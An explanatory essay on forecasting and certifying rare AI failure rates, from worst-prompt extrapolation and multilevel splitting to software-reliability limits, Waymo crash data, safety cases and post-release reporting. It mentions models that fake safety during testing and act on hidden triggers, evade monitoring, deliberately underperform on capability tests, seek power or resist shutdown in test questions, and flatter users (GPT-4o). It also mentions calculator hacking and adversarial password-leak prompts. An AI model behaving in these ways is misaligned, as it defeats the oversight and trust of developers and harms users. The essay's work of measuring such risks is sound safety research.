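A probability can't grow by equal steps for ever, because it can't exceed 1. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each prompt's failure probability p into a score:

s = −log(−log p)

All logarithms here are natural. The score has no upper or lower limit. It is −1.93 for a probability of 0.001, −1.53 for 0.01, 0.37 for 0.5 and 2.25 for 0.9.

Let S(s) be the share of prompts that score above s. If high scores thin out exponentially, the logarithm of that share falls in a straight line:

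log S(s) = a × s + b

where a is negative. Now let s(n) be the score that one prompt in n exceeds, which is about the score of the worst prompt among n. By definition S(s(n)) = 1/n, and the logarithm of 1/n is −log n, so

−log n = a × s(n) + b

s(n) = −(log n + b) / a

The forecast probability for the worst of n prompts is then exp(−exp(−s(n))). The paper's formula has log n − b instead of log n + b, which appears to be a mistake.

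In the opening example, p is 0.001 for the worst of 100 prompts and 0.01 for the worst of 1,000, so the score rises by 0.405. Adding 0.405 for each further tenfold increase in prompts gives the last two rows of the table.

| Prompts | −log p for the worst prompt | Score | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | −1.53 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | −1.12 | 0.046 |
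| 100,000 | 2.05 | −0.72 | 0.13 |

Each step multiplies −log p by two thirds. The values of a and b are about −5.68 and −15.6. With these values, the formula as printed would give a failure probability of 99% for the worst of 10,000 prompts, but the line gives 4.6%.

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in a single sample of prompts. In a sample of 1,000, they treat the highest score as the one-in-1,000 score, the second highest as the two-in-1,000 score, and so on. These scores show how risk grows from the top 1% to the top 0.1% of prompts, and the line extends that growth to rarer prompts.

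The theoretical argument for expecting a straight line is an analogy with training language models. When developers train a model on more text, the logarithm of its prediction error falls in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of the amount of text. Searching more prompts for the one most likely to produce a given answer is also a kind of optimisation, so it might follow a similar line. The analogy is loose, and the case for the method depends mainly on how accurate its forecasts are.

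### Three forecasts from one line

Worst-prompt risk is the highest failure probability among n prompts. It matters most if somebody who finds a prompt that causes the failure will use it repeatedly or share it.

A developer may also want the share of prompts whose failure probability exceeds some threshold. That share is 1/n, where n is the number of prompts at which the worst prompt reaches the threshold on the line. In the example, the line reaches 50% at about 47 million prompts, so about one prompt in 47 million would draw a bad answer more than half the time.

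For a harm so severe that one case is too many, the relevant figure is the chance of at least one failure. If each of n prompts gets one answer, that chance is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

where p₁ to pₙ are the prompts' failure probabilities. It can be high when no single prompt is very risky. If the line in the example holds for the riskiest 1% of prompts, 10,000 prompts have about a 39% chance of producing at least one bad answer, although the worst of them fails only 4.6% of the time. Jones and colleagues estimate this figure by simulation, drawing ordinary prompts from the sample and extreme ones from the line.

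### Tests on up to half a million queries

For their main test, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about making or handling dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts meant to draw out the answer. The researchers discarded prompts that contained the answer's keyword, since a real attacker wouldn't know it. They then fitted the line to samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared its forecasts with the results from separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

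Estimating so many failure probabilities by sampling answers would have taken too much computation, so the researchers mostly calculated the probability that a model would give one particular harmful sentence, or the keyword within that sentence. This takes a single run of the model per prompt. For comparison, they used a log-normal distribution, in effect fitting a bell curve to all the scores and estimating the extremes from its tail.

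The table gives the typical error as a factor, so an error of 10 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-prompt risk | 47 | 235 |
| Share of prompts over a threshold | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 19 | 330 |

The line's forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, while the log-normal fit's forecasts were too low in 72%. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten.

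The average error was a factor of 47, although 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, so the rest must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, because a model seldom produces one exact sentence, and none of the average errors exceeded two percentage points. A forecast of one in a trillion when the truth is one in a billion does little harm if the prompt is useless to an attacker at either probability. But a developer can't assume that misses of this size will happen only where they don't matter.

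In one of two more realistic tests, the researchers drew 100 or 500 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing the keyword, whatever the wording. In some cases, no prompt in the small sample had a failure probability above 50%, but the worst prompt in the larger set did. The forecasts predicted this in 75% of those cases.

The other test, which involved no attackers, used 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as a developer might write for a legal or medical assistant. The model answered multiple-choice questions in which one option had it seek power, resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The line's worst-case forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. A model's multiple-choice answers may differ from what it does in real work.

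Angell and colleagues also report reliable forecasts, using 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst among the other 70%. This is a much easier task, because the forecast covers only a little more than twice as many requests as the sample.

A developer who samples 10,000 prompts and expects a billion would be extending the line 100,000-fold. Jones and colleagues tested extensions of at most about 1,000-fold. They argue that a larger extension makes the line only a little longer, since the horizontal axis is logarithmic. This is true of the plotted line, but nobody has checked whether it stays straight over the added length. In one of their experiments, which used forecasts to decide how to spend a budget for finding dangerous prompts, the forecasts tended to be too high, and more so for longer extensions.

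### Why ten points can mislead

The forecast treats the worst of 1,000 prompts as a one-in-1,000 prompt, but prompts that bad might really turn up as often as once in 330 or as rarely as once in 20,000 (this range covers 90% of samples). An unusual worst prompt changes the slope of the line, and so the forecast. If the worst prompt in the earlier example had a failure probability of 0.005 instead of 0.01, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 4.4% instead of 13%. At 0.02, it would be 29%.

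*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) separates this noise from two other sources of error. Only the scale of the noise differs between models. With ten points and the usual way of assigning ranks, the noise makes the forecast too high on average, which may help explain why about two thirds of Jones and colleagues' worst-prompt forecasts were overestimates. Using more points reduces the noise, but the line then depends on more ordinary prompts, which are less informative about the extremes.

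A straight-line forecast can be too high or too low if the tail curves. It overestimates risk if risk grows by smaller steps as prompts get rarer, as it does when scores follow a bell curve, and underestimates risk if the steps get larger. The sample may also be too small to show the curve. Schwarzer and Niekum examined four scores from real chats, including the length of the assistant's answers and the probability of an offensive first word. In all four, the tail began to fall off faster only at values rarer than a sample of 5,000 would contain.

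The most dangerous error comes from a rare kind of prompt that the sample happens to miss. The line then describes only the other kinds. If this kind makes up a share e of all prompts, the chance that a sample of m misses it while a later set of N contains it is

(1 − e)^m × [1 − (1 − e)^N]

A kind of prompt that makes up one in 100,000 will be absent from a sample of 1,000 99% of the time, but will almost certainly appear among a million later prompts. No statistical analysis of the sample's ten highest scores can reveal it. Schwarzer and Niekum built this problem into a test in which a model had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts came from a computer search for text that made the model leak the password. By the formula, there is about an 82% chance that a sample of 44 prompts contains no such text and a set of 891 contains some. The forecasts were far too low, as intended.

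The same error can occur without being planted. Schwarzer and Niekum took real chat prompts that the WildChat collection marks as toxic and scored each by the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven open models, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and the forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all of them. In one example, which they chose for its large error, the line fitted to 250 prompts underestimated the probability for the worst of another 2,050 prompts by a factor of about 60.

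This result is worse than the one Jones and colleagues got, even though the extrapolation was much shorter. One likely reason is that the prompts came from different sources. In the misuse test, one model wrote all the prompts for a question from the same instructions, so they probably varied smoothly around a common theme. Thousands of people with different aims wrote the WildChat prompts, so the full set is more likely to contain a few prompts of a kind missing from the sample. Real traffic is more like WildChat, so a developer who replays a random sample of it should trust a straight-line extrapolation less than the misuse results suggest.

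### Training a model to have a predictable tail

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the line fits it better. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small sample and a large remainder, forecast the worst scores in the remainder from the sample, and adjust the model to shrink the error. Making the model riskier can also shrink the error. In a trial without a safeguard, the forecast improved while the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Their main method therefore blocks any adjustment that would raise a prompt's score.

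With that safeguard, the squared forecast error on new passwords fell by a factor of about 60, and the worst leak probability fell by about 40 orders of magnitude. In a second version of the game with firmer instructions, the researchers also checked for leaks later in the answer, because the training score measured only the first word. Over 8,064 sampled answers, the original 4-billion-parameter model leaked the password 388 times and the retrained one never did. Gentler training on the toxic chat prompts improved the forecast in 33 of 40 test sets and reduced the squared error about threefold overall.

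The training needs large sets of scored prompts that include the rare kinds, and the researchers tested the method only on new examples of the kinds used in training. It could make forecasts more accurate and take fewer resources for risks that a developer already knows how to produce, but it does not protect against triggers that nobody thought to include.

### Estimating a trigger without finding it

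Some triggers may have no milder versions. Suppose a model behaves well unless a message contains a particular code phrase. A message with most of the phrase might score no higher than an ordinary request for a recipe, so even ten thousand scores from messages without the full phrase would give no sign of the danger. Importance sampling, used in the methods for single prompts, doesn't help either if the altered distribution never produces the phrase.

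The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does mostly theoretical work on AI safety, argues in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) that researchers might be able to estimate how often a model would fail by studying its internal workings, without seeing an input that makes it fail. It gives the example of an assistant whose suggestions count as catastrophic only if they are extreme in 20 particular ways at once. Researchers might find the internal feature that produces each of the 20, and measure that each feature is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, all 20 are active together with probability (1/100)^20, or 10^−40.

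The Center's main concern is a model that pretends to be safe during testing and waits for a real opportunity to do harm. Such a model would sometimes mistake a test for an opportunity, though perhaps so rarely that testers never see it happen. A safe model would almost never take a complicated catastrophic action by accident. The estimate therefore only needs to be precise enough to distinguish a tiny probability from a far smaller one.

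The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the features are independent. If one hidden condition turns on all 20 features together, the true probability could be as high as one in 100, and the estimate would be too low by 38 orders of magnitude. The Center gives a simpler example. The first layer of a network computes a yes-or-no answer that is hard to predict, and the second layer computes it again and checks whether the two answers match. They always match, but an estimator that models each layer separately treats them as two independent coin flips and puts the chance of a match at 50%. The Center considers this flaw fundamental to modelling a network one layer at a time, and hopes to track all the layers together.

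Estimating such probabilities accurately for every possible network is also at least as hard as problems that computer scientists believe no efficient method can solve. The Center responds that a trained model isn't an arbitrary network, because a training process with limited resources produced it, and that a parallel process might use the same information to predict the model's behaviour, though nobody has built such a process for a language model.

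An estimate also applies only to the inputs that testers describe. A deceptive model might behave well until it sees the solution to a cryptographic puzzle, which it expects somebody to publish one day. If the testers can't generate that solution, their estimate will leave out the harm it could trigger.

### Early tests on small models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared this approach with searching for inputs. They estimated how often a given token would be a model's top prediction for the next token, using models with one, two and four layers and random token sequences from eight sources, such as English words or fragments of program code. They chose tokens that were the top prediction on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs, and found the true rates by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each method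 could use only about 65,000 runs, too few to see most of these events even once.

Two of the methods used importance sampling on the inputs, favouring tokens or whole sequences likely to produce the target. The other two used the model's internal activity. The cruder one fitted a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score among the other outputs. The better one split the final internal state for each input into two parts, assumed the parts were independent, and paired every first part with every second part. This produced about 4.3 billion artificial states from 65,000 real ones, enough to include some very rare events.

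Importance sampling did best, followed by the pairing method. The bell curve did barely better than guessing the same number every time. Wu and Hilton still think estimation from internals is worth pursuing, because in some cases searching for an input that produces the rare output must fail. One example is a hash function, which scrambles any text into a number of fixed length. It is practically impossible to find a text that yields one chosen number, but the probability of that number is easy to estimate because a good hash function behaves as if its output were random.

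*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives methods that estimate the average output of a simple kind of neural network without running it on any inputs, and that can beat sampling. These networks have random weights, so they lack the learned structure that could hide a trigger in a trained model.

### Reaching a rare event in steps

Multilevel splitting breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. If a tenth of cases pass a first threshold, a tenth of those pass a second, and so on through six thresholds, the final event has a probability of one in a million. A researcher can estimate each step with a modest number of samples. The hard part is finding thresholds that lead towards the failure.

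Parulekar and Liu apply this to the internal states of the small models that Wu and Hilton used. They score each state in a population by how far the target token is ahead of or behind the most likely other token. They discard the states below a threshold, copy the rest, and move each copy a little at random without letting it fall back below the threshold. They repeat this with higher thresholds until the target token is the most likely, then multiply the shares that survived each round to estimate the probability. A distribution fitted to normal states keeps the copies realistic, but the final states may not correspond to any text that a user could type.

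Wu and Hilton's importance sampling often found no examples of the rarest events and returned an estimate of zero. The pairing method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for these events. Parulekar and Liu's method was closer to the truth on average, though its errors varied more from token to token.

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a more realistic problem. It estimates the rate of forbidden answers per conversation turn in a population where a known fraction of users are attackers. A language model attacked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 20-turn conversations, and a second Meta model judged whether each answer broke the rules. The thresholds came from the judge's internal states, which separate safe answers from unsafe ones. For attacker fractions between one in 1,000 and one in 10, the estimates were within 2.6% of the reference values on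 average. But the reference values were uncertain by about 28%, so differences that small mean little.

Wang and colleagues also got their low probabilities by multiplying the attack success rate, which was 5% to 25%, by the fraction of users who are attackers. With one attacker per 1,000 users and a 10% success rate, the result is one in 10,000. Ordinary users contribute almost nothing to this estimate, although their rare accidents are the hardest part to estimate. When the researchers switched to a different style of attack, the error rose to about 42% until they recalibrated the method with labelled examples of the new style. A developer whose users invent a new kind of attack would have no such examples at first.

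### When underestimates cost more

Wu and Hilton scored each method with a loss that penalises underestimates more than overestimates. For a true probability p and an estimate q, it is

p/q − log(p/q) − 1

Under Wu and Hilton's measure, an estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true answers. Parulekar and Liu point out that nobody has the true answers in practice, and their own measure needs no such adjustment. When its penalty for underestimates is set to 1.5, a tenfold error has the same loss in either direction. At 2, the measure is nearly identical to Wu and Hilton's.

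When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, multilevel splitting did better than the pairing method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized more, the pairing method did better. Parulekar and Liu conclude that an auditor worried about catastrophes might reasonably prefer the pairing method even though it is less accurate.

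Schwarzer and Niekum instead penalise forecasts equally for being too high and too low, because an overestimate whose size varies from model to model is not a dependable safety margin. A developer who adds a margin to an accurate forecast knows how large that margin is. This seems the better policy where an accurate method exists. The pairing method's bias comes from a false assumption about a model's internal states, and nobody has shown that the bias would be in the same direction in a large model.

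Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their estimate has at most a 5% chance of being more than 20 times too high. Safety decisions need a limit on how far the estimate could be too low, which the proof doesn't provide. The straight-line method has no built-in guarantee in either direction. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates and a test of whether the sample has reached the tail among the improvements still to make.

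## Why testing may never certify a very low failure rate

Engineers who write software for aircraft and reactors had to guard against rare disasters long before language models existed. Some of them calculated how much testing it would take to prove that such software almost never fails, and concluded that that much testing was impractical. Self-driving cars now offer a large real-world test of their argument.

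### A million years of testing

Designers of life-critical systems have traditionally aimed for a failure probability between one in 10 million and one in a billion over a mission of one to ten hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test a system against the strictest version of that target. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails about once in 10 billion hours, so a single copy would run for 1.14 million years, on average, before failing. Testing ten copies at once would cut the wait to 114,000 years, and 10,000 copies to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, thought such systems too expensive to test more than about ten at once. By the rule of three, being 95% confident that the system meets the target takes 30 billion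 hours of testing without a failure, three times the average time to one failure.

Software doesn't wear out, so the calculation needs a different source of chance. A program fails when it receives an input that exposes a fault already in the code, and the outside world supplies the inputs more or less at random. If K inputs arrive each hour and each has a probability p of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is

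1 − (1 − p)^(Kt)

A flight-control program that receives ten inputs a second handles 360,000 of them in ten hours. To meet the target, it must fail on no more than about three inputs in 10^15.

Butler and Finelli found one exception. If a system receives only one input a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure falls to 1.3 years. At one input a month, it falls to 16 days. They gave this exception little weight because flight controls receive inputs much more often, and the tester must also check whether every answer is right. Ashmore (2014), of the British defence ministry's research laboratory, is more hopeful. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, he argues that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

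A chatbot resembles the slow system in that a developer can run thousands of test conversations at once. But the more a chatbot is used, the more test conversations the developer needs. Suppose a chatbot holds a billion conversations a day, and its developer wants to show that it will cause fewer than one catastrophe a year. Showing that the rate is below one in 365 billion conversations takes about 1.1 trillion test conversations without a catastrophe. That is three years of the chatbot's entire traffic, and a grader would have to read all of it.

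Testers usually fix each fault they find, so the program improves as they work. Reliability growth models use the record of past fixes to predict how often the repaired program will fail. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight-control target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. For the experiment's other five programs, finding the last fault before meeting the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

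Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each fails on one run in a million and their failures are independent, two will fail together on only about three runs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli point out that testers can't confirm this independence without running the combined system for as long as they would have to run a single program with the same reliability.

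### What a clean record says about the future

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two specialists in software reliability, made a Bayesian version of the argument, also in 1993. It starts from what the tester believes about the failure rate before the test and updates that belief with the result. Let λ be the unknown number of failures per hour. A system with rate λ runs for t hours without failing with probability e^(−λt). If the tester begins by treating all values of λ as equally plausible, then after t clean hours the plausibility of each value is proportional to e^(−λt). Averaging the chance of surviving s more hours over those values gives

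t / (t + s)

When s equals t, the result is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one.

The same formula works if t and s count conversations. After a million clean test conversations, the chance that the next billion will also be clean is about 0.1%. For a 95% chance, the developer would need 19 billion clean test conversations.

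The result depends on what the tester believes before testing. If the tester treats all failure rates as equally plausible, a rate between 1,000 and 1,001 failures an hour is as likely as one between zero and one, which is a very pessimistic assumption for any working program. Another common way of expressing ignorance gives more weight to low rates, which raises the chance of a second failure-free run from 50% to 71%.

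Real knowledge about the program changes the answer much more. Suppose the tester thinks there is a 50% chance that the program has no dangerous fault. If it does have one, the tester expects about one failure in 1,000 hours, and treats the possible rates as exponentially distributed around that average. A faulty program would have only a 10% chance of surviving 9,000 hours of testing. After a clean test of that length, the chance that the program has no dangerous fault rises to 91%, and the chance that it runs another 9,000 hours without failure is 96%.

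The sceptics accept this arithmetic but ask where the 50% came from. It can't have come from the test, so it must rest on other evidence, such as a mathematical proof or the record of similar programs. For a new AI model, there is no strong evidence of either kind. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood concludes that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest".

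### Self-driving cars as a test of the argument

About 1.09 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they do no worse. The rule of three gives a minimum of 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Stronger claims take much longer to establish, as the table shows.

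| What the cars must show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than that of human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Their own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Rate below the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

The last row assumes an 80% chance that the test detects the difference. Kalra and Paddock concluded that nobody could establish the safety of driverless cars by test-driving them before release.

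Ten years later, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has driven roughly that first distance. It reports that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Per million miles, its cars were in 0.67 crashes that injured somebody, against 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets, or about 182 crashes in total where human drivers would have had 1,023. Its cars were in about 3 crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, where human drivers would have had about 58. With only three cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 15% of the human one, but even 15% would be a large improvement.

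Waymo estimated the human figures from police reports in the same cities. It left out motorways, weighted the districts by how much its cars drive there, and raised the count of injury crashes because people don't report all of them. An independent study supports the main result. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million of the miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes than among human drivers, almost the same as Waymo's own 82%. In Austin, where the sample was small, the overall crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers'.

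Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately, according to Clubic's French news report *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. At the national rate, human drivers would have killed about three people over the 271 million miles that Waymo's cars have driven. Even if those cars had been in no fatal crashes, that distance would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's minimum.

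So the record supports the sceptics' arithmetic, since injuries are common enough to measure but deaths are still too rare. It also supports their point about timing, because Waymo gathered most of this evidence while carrying paying passengers, after it had decided that the cars were safe enough.

### Failures and updates

The 275 million miles assume that nothing goes wrong. If one death occurs, the test must be long enough that one death or none would be a one-in-twenty fluke at the human rate. Writing m for the expected number of deaths, the condition is

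e^(−m) × (1 + m) = 0.05

and m is about 4.7. The requirement therefore rises from 3/p to 4.7/p, or 435 million miles. With two deaths it is 578 million. A tester who plans to stop at 275 million miles, but carries on to 435 million after seeing a death, has also given the cars two chances to pass. Cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

It is easier to show that driverless cars are safer than human drivers if the difference is large. If driverless cars really caused 90% fewer deaths, a test of 435 million miles that allows one death would have a 92% chance of showing that they were safer. Waymo added about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, so at that pace it will reach 435 million within a year.

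All these calculations treat the cars as one unchanging system. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 message to a mailing list on system safety, Derek Jones quotes Strigini's defence of Kalra and Paddock. Strigini says their conclusion is right if accident-free driving is the only evidence, and notes that it assumes neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Waymo approves each software release separately, so its total combines the records of successive versions. On the strictest reading, every release restarts the count. Waymo would then have to leave its software unchanged for about 16 months to drive 275 million miles with one version, and nobody would want it to delay safety fixes for that long.

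On a less strict reading, miles driven on earlier software still count for something, because engineers who change only one part of it can argue that the rest behaves as before. This argument is weaker for language models, because further training can change any part of a model's behaviour. For example, calculator hacking appeared in GPT-5.1 although GPT-5 had never shown it. A developer who releases a new model every few months has little time to build up a long failure-free record for any of them.

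### Why attacking a model gives no rate

In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people or other models try to make a system fail. A skilled tester may find a failure in an afternoon that would otherwise appear only after millions of ordinary conversations. But as with OpenAI's hard prompts, the failure rate on the testers' inputs can't be converted into a rate for ordinary use, because nobody knows how often users will send similar inputs.

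Suppose one attack in 200 breaks a model in testing. The same test result is consistent with a failure rate in use of about one in 200,000, if one user message in 1,000 resembles those attacks, or one in 2 billion, if only one message in 10 million does.

An adversarial search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret, because the model may be safe or the testers may not have thought of the right attack. Testers can't use the rule of three to bound the failure rate in use from 10,000 failed attacks, because the attacks are not a random sample of what users will do. Adversarial testing is still the quickest way to learn that a failure exists, and one failure is enough to refute a claim that the model never fails.

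### What sceptics propose instead

Butler and Finelli saw only two options, and neither appealed to them. Engineers could accept a failure rate high enough to measure, or they could stop relying on experiments to prove reliability. In practice, developers combine tests with other reasons for trust in a written argument called a safety case. They state a claim about a system in a particular use, break it into smaller claims, and give evidence for each. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a version of its software is ready, and says it uses its crash statistics to check that process afterwards.

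AI developers have begun to do something similar. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argue that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* describes the report as the first time a developer had made something like a safety case for a model.

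Such arguments often multiply several probabilities, each large enough to measure. For sabotage, the chain could be

P(harm) = P(the model tries) × P(it is able to succeed) × P(monitoring misses it)

If tests show that the model tries to cause harm in fewer than one task in 10,000, succeeds in fewer than 1% of attempts and escapes monitoring less than 10% of the time, the product of these rates is below one in 10 million. No single test has to cover 10 million tasks. The multiplication is valid only if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. It could fail if the model acted only when nobody was watching, or if one fault disabled several layers of defence.

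The middle factor is the easiest to test. To find out whether a model could sabotage a system, testers can tell it to try, with all the help they can give it. If it fails in all of 300 attempts, its chance of success is probably below 1%, provided it was doing its best. A developer can also limit this factor directly by denying the model access to live systems or money.

The argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited weakens as models improve. A developer can't apply it to a more capable model without testing that model's abilities again, and a model that deliberately underperformed in those tests would make the argument look stronger than it is.

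Anthropic's reports now cover more than sabotage. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the 186-page report from August 2026 covers three dangers: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part on automated research in the February 2026 report. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* said that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that this risk was very low.

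Engineers in the nuclear and space industries quantify such arguments with probabilistic risk assessment. They list the sequences of events that could end in disaster, estimate the probability of each step, and combine the results. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why the method doesn't transfer directly to AI. Engineers can calculate a power grid's reliability from the known failure rates of its transformers and breakers, but a neural network has no comparable parts, and an AI system may fail in ways that no one listed. The paper therefore asks assessors to place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and to record their evidence and assumptions.

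A band chosen by judgement doesn't meet Littlewood's standard of scientific justification. But choosing one forces assessors to state their prior belief, and the Bayesian calculation shows that most of the conclusion depends on that belief. Critics can then dispute a particular assumption.

### Replies to the sceptics

One reply is that severe failures usually have milder versions, which are common enough to count and could be used to estimate the severe rate. Waymo's data allow a rough check. In the human-driver benchmark, about 5.7% of injury crashes involve a serious injury or a death. At that share, Waymo's 182 injury crashes would include about ten serious ones, but there were about three.

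The forecast was of the right order of magnitude and erred on the side of caution. One reason may be that almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, compared with a sixth for human drivers, and these tend to be milder than crashes at junctions. But the forecast could as easily be too low for a system whose mild faults are rare and whose severe ones are not. Sheahan and Carroll found that language models' everyday lapses closely matched their scores on tests of dangerous behaviour, which supports the idea of common precursors. But everyday lapses would give no warning of a hidden trigger that has no milder form.

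Another reply is that a tester can learn more from a language model than whether it failed. Butler and Finelli based their testing times on observed failures, and the internal structure they modelled was a set of program versions that vote. With a language model, the tester can also see how probable each answer was. Importance sampling uses these probabilities to measure rare events with fewer trials, and Yang and colleagues reduced the number enough to greatly weaken the claim that measuring a rare event always takes an impossible number of trials. The method doesn't certify a low failure rate, because the altered model it samples from may miss an important way of failing.

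Researchers have also begun to prove bounds on failure rates. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) treat all possible answers to one prompt as a tree in which each branch adds a token. Multiplying the token probabilities along a path gives the probability of that answer. Their program uses directions in the model's internal activity to search the branches that look most likely to turn harmful. When a partial answer is already harmful, the program adds that branch's probability to a running total. Even if the search goes badly, this total can never exceed the true failure probability, so it is a guaranteed lower bound.

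In one experiment, researchers asked Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B model for the ingredients of an explosive, and counted an answer as harmful if it named any of three chemicals. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers, which put the probability of one between zero and 4.9%. The tree search, with the same budget and settings, proved that the probability was at least six in 10 million. The upper bound is therefore about 80,000 times the lower bound.

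The proof also gives only a lower bound on the failure probability, which can show that a model is more dangerous than some limit but cannot certify that it is safe. Certification needs an upper bound, which Nazeri and colleagues still get from ordinary sampling. The tree search could in principle provide one by adding up the probabilities of harmless answers instead. But to prove a failure probability below one in a million, it would have to examine answers that together make up 99.9999% of the model's output, and for all but very short replies there are far too many of them. The method also covers only one prompt at a time. Nazeri and colleagues plan to extend it to whole populations of prompts, which a developer would need for any claim about users.

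## Counting rare harms after release

If a harm is too rare to measure with any practical test, a developer can still release the system and count how often the harm occurs among its users. Drug regulators track side effects this way. Trials find the common ones before approval, and reports from doctors and patients reveal the rare ones once millions of people have taken the drug. The drawback is that people must suffer the harm before anyone can count it.

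For example, the main COVID-19 vaccine trials enrolled tens of thousands of people but did not show that some of the vaccines can cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, mostly in young men. Suppose it affects one in 20,000 vaccinated young men. A trial that vaccinated 3,000 young men would have a 14% chance of including a case, and one case would be weak evidence because ordinary viral infections also cause myocarditis. Among a million vaccinated young men, there would be about 50 cases.

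Patients and doctors in the United States can report suspected side effects to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which two federal health agencies run. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) explain that the agencies look for and investigate conditions that people report more often than the normal rate would predict. Myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination was one such condition.

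Users of AI systems already do something similar informally. They complained on social media that OpenAI's flattering April 2025 update to GPT-4o encouraged people to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. That fault was common and easy to notice, but a harm that affects one user in a million, weeks into a private conversation, is much less likely to become known.

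### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can limit the harm from a new model by giving it to a small share of users and widening access only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose the model seriously harms one user in a million, and 8 million people use it in an early stage. On average there would be eight cases, and the chance of none is 0.03%.

But the developer learns only of reported cases. If each case has a one in ten chance of being reported, the expected number of reports is 0.8, and the chance of receiving none is e^(−0.8), or 45%.

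| Users in the stage | Expected cases | Expected reports | Chance of no report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 1 million | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 8 million | 8 | 0.8 | 45% |
| 30 million | 30 | 3 | 5% |
| 100 million | 100 | 10 | under 0.01% |

A developer who wants a 95% chance of hearing about this harm therefore needs 30 million users, about 30 of whom will be harmed. Releasing the model to that many people first is still far better than releasing it to 800 million at once, which would harm about 800.

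The rule of three also needs adjusting for underreporting. If there are no reports from 8 million users, the upper bound on the harm rate is 3 divided by the product of 8 million and the share of cases that people report. This is about 4 per million if people report one case in ten, and 38 per million if they report one in a hundred. Nobody knows that share for chatbots, so an absence of reports supports only a loose bound.

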